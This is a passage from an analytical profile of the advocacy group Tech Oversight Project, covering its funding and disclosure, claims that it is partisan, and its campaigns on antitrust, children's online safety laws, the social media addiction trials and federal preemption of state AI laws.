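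The "100%" figure would also mean that no money comes from individuals, although they have been able to donate since the launch through ActBlue, an online payment service used mainly for donations to Democrats and progressive causes. The Tech Oversight Project's *Support Tech Oversight* page offers one-time and monthly contributions. ActBlue's 501(c)(4) arm processes them and passes the money on within 30 days.

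Some everyday people may well support the group, but they probably don't provide much of its money. Raising $910,105 in gifts of $25 would take more than 36,000 donations, and a campaign of that size normally needs mailing lists, advertising and staff. The group attributed only $22,106 of its 2024 spending to fundraising. Of that, $20,610 was exactly a tenth of Haworth's pay, and nearly all the rest was payroll tax. The group also attributed a tenth of her pay to fundraising in 2022 and 2023. It looks as if Haworth, as executive director, spends part of her time asking a few large donors for money. The group had at least one donor of $5,000 or more in each of the three years, because it had to complete the schedule for such donors.

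The known grants are consistent with this but explain only part of the group's income. Omidyar Network's $150,000 grant was approved in December, and the group records income when the cash arrives, so the grant could represent 19% of revenue in 2023 or 16% in 2024. DuckDuckGo's gifts came to 2% of revenue in 2022, 6% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. Even if the Omidyar grant arrived in 2023, the two donors together provided only about a quarter of that year's income. The size of the launch grants, the amounts from Economic Security Project Action and the source of most of the money since then are not public.

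### Partisan and donor-driven?

InfluenceWatch argues that the group is partisan. It calls the group left-of-center, stresses Haworth's work for the Democratic Party's campaign organisations, and describes ActBlue as a "passthrough" affiliated with the party. InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action* calls that funder a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, another left-leaning 501(c)(4), although the funder files its own tax returns.

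Most of this is accurate, and a group anxious to look neutral could have chosen a different payment service. But InfluenceWatch shows where the staff and money came from, not that the group works for the Democratic Party. A party organisation would be unlikely to have spent 2022 pressuring Schumer and vulnerable Democratic senators.

The causes also had Republican support, as the committee vote on S. 2992 showed. Groups on the right and the left backed the No Big Tech Money pledge when it launched in 2023. According to The Hill's *Congressional leaders urged to reject ‘Big Tech’ money*, the campaign wrote to Democrats Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries and Republicans Mitch McConnell and Kevin McCarthy. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Group Pressures 2024 Presidential Candidates to Turn Down Big Tech* reported that the campaign wanted presidential candidates to sign too. DuckDuckGo's 2025 donations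 also went to two groups on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Bull Moose Project (DuckDuckGo, 2025).

It is harder to judge whether donors determine what the group does. Omidyar Network says that its grantees have "complete control" over their programmes and public statements, and no funder is known to have a seat on the board. But funders can have influence without formal control. Omidyar Network doesn't accept unsolicited proposals and picks the groups it funds according to its own priorities, so it has little need to give them instructions. At the end of 2024 the Tech Oversight Project had enough in reserve for about three and a half months at that year's rate of spending, so losing one large donor would hurt it, as Haworth must know.

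DuckDuckGo also has a commercial interest in the group's work, because its search engine competes with Google and stands to gain if Congress stops Google from favouring its own services. The company publishes its donations, which are too small to suggest that it directs the group. But the Tech Oversight Project routinely attacks opponents for taking money from companies with a stake in the outcome, and the same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to its own funding from DuckDuckGo.

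Disclosure is the group's weakest point. In July 2025 Haworth complained that companies like Meta "secretly fund groups and refuse to answer questions about it". The No Big Tech Money pledge asks federal candidates to be more selective about donors, and the law requires those candidates to publicly name anyone who gives them more than $200. The Tech Oversight Project named its two main funders at its launch, which the law didn't require. But it has never published a full list of donors, which would settle most questions about its funding, and its later description of itself names none.

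## How the mission widened from antitrust to child safety and AI

While campaigning for its two antitrust bills, the Tech Oversight Project had three aims: antitrust legislation, more control for people over their personal data, and "repercussions for spreading disinformation". It listed them in *The Issue*, which probably dates from 2022 because it describes the bills as gaining momentum. The group now wants laws on antitrust, online safety, privacy and artificial intelligence, and no longer lists disinformation among its aims. It works in state legislatures as well as in Washington.

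The new wording had appeared by November 2025 in *About The Dispatch*, the introduction to the Tech Oversight Project's weekly newsletter, but the group's work had changed earlier. By autumn 2024 it was commenting on children's safety laws in Maryland and Congress, and in January 2025 it published a poll in which most respondents opposed fast-tracking AI data centres. It also continued its antitrust work and supported the Justice Department's proposals to break up Google.

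In its early statement of aims, the group already accused tech companies of knowingly targeting children and teenagers with addictive products. In 2022 it used this as one more reason to pass antitrust bills, but it later asked for laws that addressed the harm itself.

### One cause for different harms

Haworth presents antitrust, child safety and AI as one problem, in which a few companies have become too powerful for customers or governments to restrain. Mozilla's *Tech Oversight Project*, a profile of her work on AI, describes her as pressing for competition and consumer protection so that AI doesn't repeat the harms and "market consolidation" of social media. In a May 2025 MSNBC opinion article, which the Tech Oversight Project republished, she applied the same reasoning to the GENIUS Act, a cryptocurrency bill, warning that it would let some of the biggest companies in history run their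 own financial systems.

The political half of the argument is well supported. NetChoice opposed the antitrust bill S. 2992 in 2022, sued to block Maryland's children's code in 2025, and objected to proposed audits of AI developers in 2026. A company that can pay for opposition to antitrust bills can also pay for opposition to child safety and AI rules.

The economic half is less convincing, at least for child safety. TikTok and Snap compete with Instagram for teenagers' attention, and families have sued all three over similar features. More competition might produce a safer alternative, or it might make every company try harder to keep teenagers scrolling. Antitrust law alone probably wouldn't solve that, so it makes sense that the group also wants rules on design.

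### State design codes and the Kids Online Safety Act

A design code regulates how a service works for children. It typically requires companies to assess the risks of their features and give young users strong privacy settings by default. For example, strangers couldn't see a 13-year-old's location unless someone changed the setting.

Maryland's code took effect on October 1, 2024. NetChoice challenged it in February 2025, in a lawsuit that the Tech Oversight Project said Google and Meta had funded. Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a code in 2024 but signed one in June 2025, which Tech Oversight counted as the fourth in the country. California's code spent years in court before a federal appeals court allowed most of it to stand in March 2026, according to Tech Oversight.

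Haworth has backed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. She has opposed the House's versions. In a December 1, 2025 statement, she called one of them "toxic and toothless" and accused House Republicans of using it to win a permanent ban on state AI laws (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). In March 2026, she called a House committee's package a "Trojan horse" that would override state laws and bail the industry out in court, according to the Tech Oversight Project.

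The House passed its package, the KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026. The act combines many proposals, including a version of KOSA and wider privacy protections for minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Five weeks later, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a tougher set of bills. The House had left out the duty of reasonable care, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026). The Senate package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots.

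Whether the House bill would override stronger state laws is disputed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said its language would have prevented the big social media cases in California. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said it was written precisely so that states could pass and enforce stronger laws. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) quoted both. Haworth criticized the March text, before House lawmakers announced a bipartisan deal, but Cantwell made much the same complaint about the later version.

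The companies also disagree about who should check children's ages. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that give the job to app stores, mostly Apple's and Google's. Meta has lobbied for a federal version, the App Store Accountability Act. In June 2026 it dropped its opposition to KOSA after reports that the White House was packaging KOSA with the app store bill and limits on state AI laws. Fight for the Future, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, noted that Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest already supported KOSA. The companies' positions are awkward for Haworth, who had said KOSA would hold "Big Tech's feet to the fire", although Meta may have cared more about the rest of the package.

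### The social media addiction trials

On February 2, 2026, as the first trial over social media addiction began, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) launched a website of evidence from the cases: employees' emails and messages, internal presentations and expert testimony. Haworth hoped it would persuade lawmakers to act. The website was another piece of opposition research, but this time the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the documents and the group only had to make them easy to find.

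More than 2,000 plaintiffs accused the companies of knowingly designing addictive products. With so many cases, courts hold a few "bellwether" trials first to help both sides judge what the rest are worth. The first of 24 in California concerned a young woman known as K.G.M., who said social media had caused her anxiety, depression and body image problems. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On March 25 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded damages.

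Haworth called the verdict an "earthquake" and said, in a statement from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), that the products "were purposefully designed to harm". That claim goes further than a finding of negligence, which means that a company failed to take reasonable care and doesn't require a jury to decide that anyone wanted to hurt children. Meta later asked the judge to throw out the verdict. In a May statement from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), Haworth attributed the request to "disdain for regular people deciding their fate".

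In May all four companies settled the first federal case brought by a school district. Haworth said they were "running away from the very test cases they chose", according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). The defendants had picked this case to go first, presumably because they thought their chances were good, so she had a point, although companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. The next school district trial, involving Tucson, is due in January 2027.

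The largest result came on August 26, 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the deal ended a trial in Oakland and settled the claims of 47 states. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) put the maximum at $17.1 billion and reported that the deal also covered the District of Columbia and several territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join the settlement.

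EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) put the settlement at about $18 billion and noted that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts would continue. EPIC, a privacy group, credited years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general. The Tech Oversight Project contributed to that pressure, but the states and families had sued well before it put their evidence online, so the website can't have had much effect on the outcome.

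### Objections about privacy and free speech

Some of the sharpest criticism of these measures comes from digital rights groups rather than the industry. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in Techdirt's *Protect the kids* that the KIDS Act would lead companies to check everyone's age. The bill's KOSA section disclaims any such requirement, but the package sets different age rules for different services, so a company worried about breaking one might find it safest to check all its users. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology also objected to "mandates to hand over more and more personal details", as quoted in *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

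Suppose a law requires a video site to turn off autoplay for anyone under 17. The site can turn it off for everyone without checking ages, or it can find out who is under 17. The more money autoplay makes, the more likely the site is to check ages. Adults would then have to prove their age, or let software estimate it, to keep autoplay, even though the law doesn't restrict it for them.

The Meta settlement has made this less hypothetical. David Greene of EFF wrote in Techdirt's *Teens* that the settlement requires age estimation for all users and requires Meta to collect and keep more information about teenagers. He also worried about what teenagers would be able to read, because Meta has struggled to restrict "age inappropriate" material without hiding information about sexuality and reproductive health. EFF (2026) warned of data breaches and government demands for the data.

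Haworth mostly answers that the problem is the product, not what people post on it. In her statements on the trials, she focuses on infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic feeds. This answer works well for laws that regulate those features directly, but less well for a general duty to prevent harm. A platform that fears liability for users' depression might hide posts about depression, including helpful ones.

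The privacy objection remains, because even a rule about autoplay may require a site to know which users are children. Haworth also supports the GUARD Act, which as introduced in 2025 would have required chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Some loss of privacy may be worth accepting to protect children, but supporters of these bills should say how much they would accept.

The move into child safety has also divided the group from old allies. Fight for the Future, which coordinated the 2022 lobbying day for the antitrust bills, now campaigns against KOSA.

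### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the federal budget bill. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so the ban could have passed without Democratic votes. The Tech Oversight Project condemned it at once, arguing that it would cancel existing laws such as those against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In June it published a list of ten things conservatives hated about the proposal. Conservatives were a sensible audience because Republicans controlled both chambers.

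On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, through an amendment led by the Republican Marsha Blackburn and Cantwell. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail. In September he introduced a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. The Tech Oversight Project warned that the Trump administration could use the waivers to trade away protections for children and older people.

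President Trump called for a single federal AI standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order the next month (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. In a December 12 statement, Haworth predicted that it would "almost certainly backfire" and that Democratic states would keep legislating while Republican states fell behind (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Her prediction about Democratic states looks right so far. New York enacted the RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced AI models, later in December, and Illinois lawmakers passed an AI safety bill in May 2026.

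By then the industry was spending heavily on the 2026 elections. In April the group and 13 other organisations asked several House Democrats to disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future, a super PAC that the AI industry funds. One of those Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, later supported the next attempt to limit state laws.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, report accidents and accept outside audits, with penalties of $1 million per violation. Haworth opposed the draft in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up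 child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

The word "nothing" is wrong, given the audits and penalties. The draft would also leave many state laws in place, including several California measures on chatbots and deepfakes, although it would override the state's rule on disclosing training data. Haworth's worry about enforcement is better supported. States could still sue AI companies, but the federal government could freeze any of these cases by filing its own, so an administration friendly to the industry might protect a company by taking over the lawsuit. Her criticism of the draft is her latest known public statement. The group's website lists her as executive director.

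### The OpenAI Files

On June 18, 2025, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project, another nonprofit watchdog, released a long report on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes the joint report as drawing on more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees. The report covers restrictive non-disclosure agreements, threats to employees' shares, broken safety commitments and board members' possible conflicts of interest.

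Its main subject was OpenAI's plan to change its legal structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later took investors' money under a cap on profits. Under a tenfold cap, for example, a $1 million investment could return at most $10 million, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The two groups wanted to keep the caps and feared that control would pass from the nonprofit's board to a company with duties to shareholders. In May, OpenAI had already dropped a plan to make the business independent of the nonprofit. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, which left the nonprofit formally in charge but removed the caps.

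Fortune's Beatrice Nolan noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) that much of the material was already public. OpenAI didn't respond to her request for comment. The report was useful because it gathered scattered court filings, news stories and posts in one place. Haworth accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of self-dealing and lying to board members, and said lawmakers should be as wary of the company as they had learned to be of the rest of Big Tech.

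### Consumer harm and loss of control

Haworth's objections to the executive order, the Great American AI Act and OpenAI are about corporate influence, dangerous products and the loss of state protections. A different concern is common among AI safety researchers, that people could lose the ability to direct or shut down very capable systems, and she has made no known direct statement about it. When she introduced the OpenAI Files, she spoke of "overpromised artificial intelligence", which suggests some doubt about the industry's forecasts. The OpenAI Files took those forecasts more seriously and argued that a company expecting to automate most human labour must meet exceptionally high standards.

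The difference is clearest in the reactions to the Great American AI Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws, according to ArcaMax. Haworth saw nothing of value in the draft. They opposed the limits because of different fears, but their agreement has been enough for the Tech Oversight Project to work with AI safety groups. It supported New York's RAISE Act throughout the 2025 session, and AI safety organisations signed its letter about Leading the Future.
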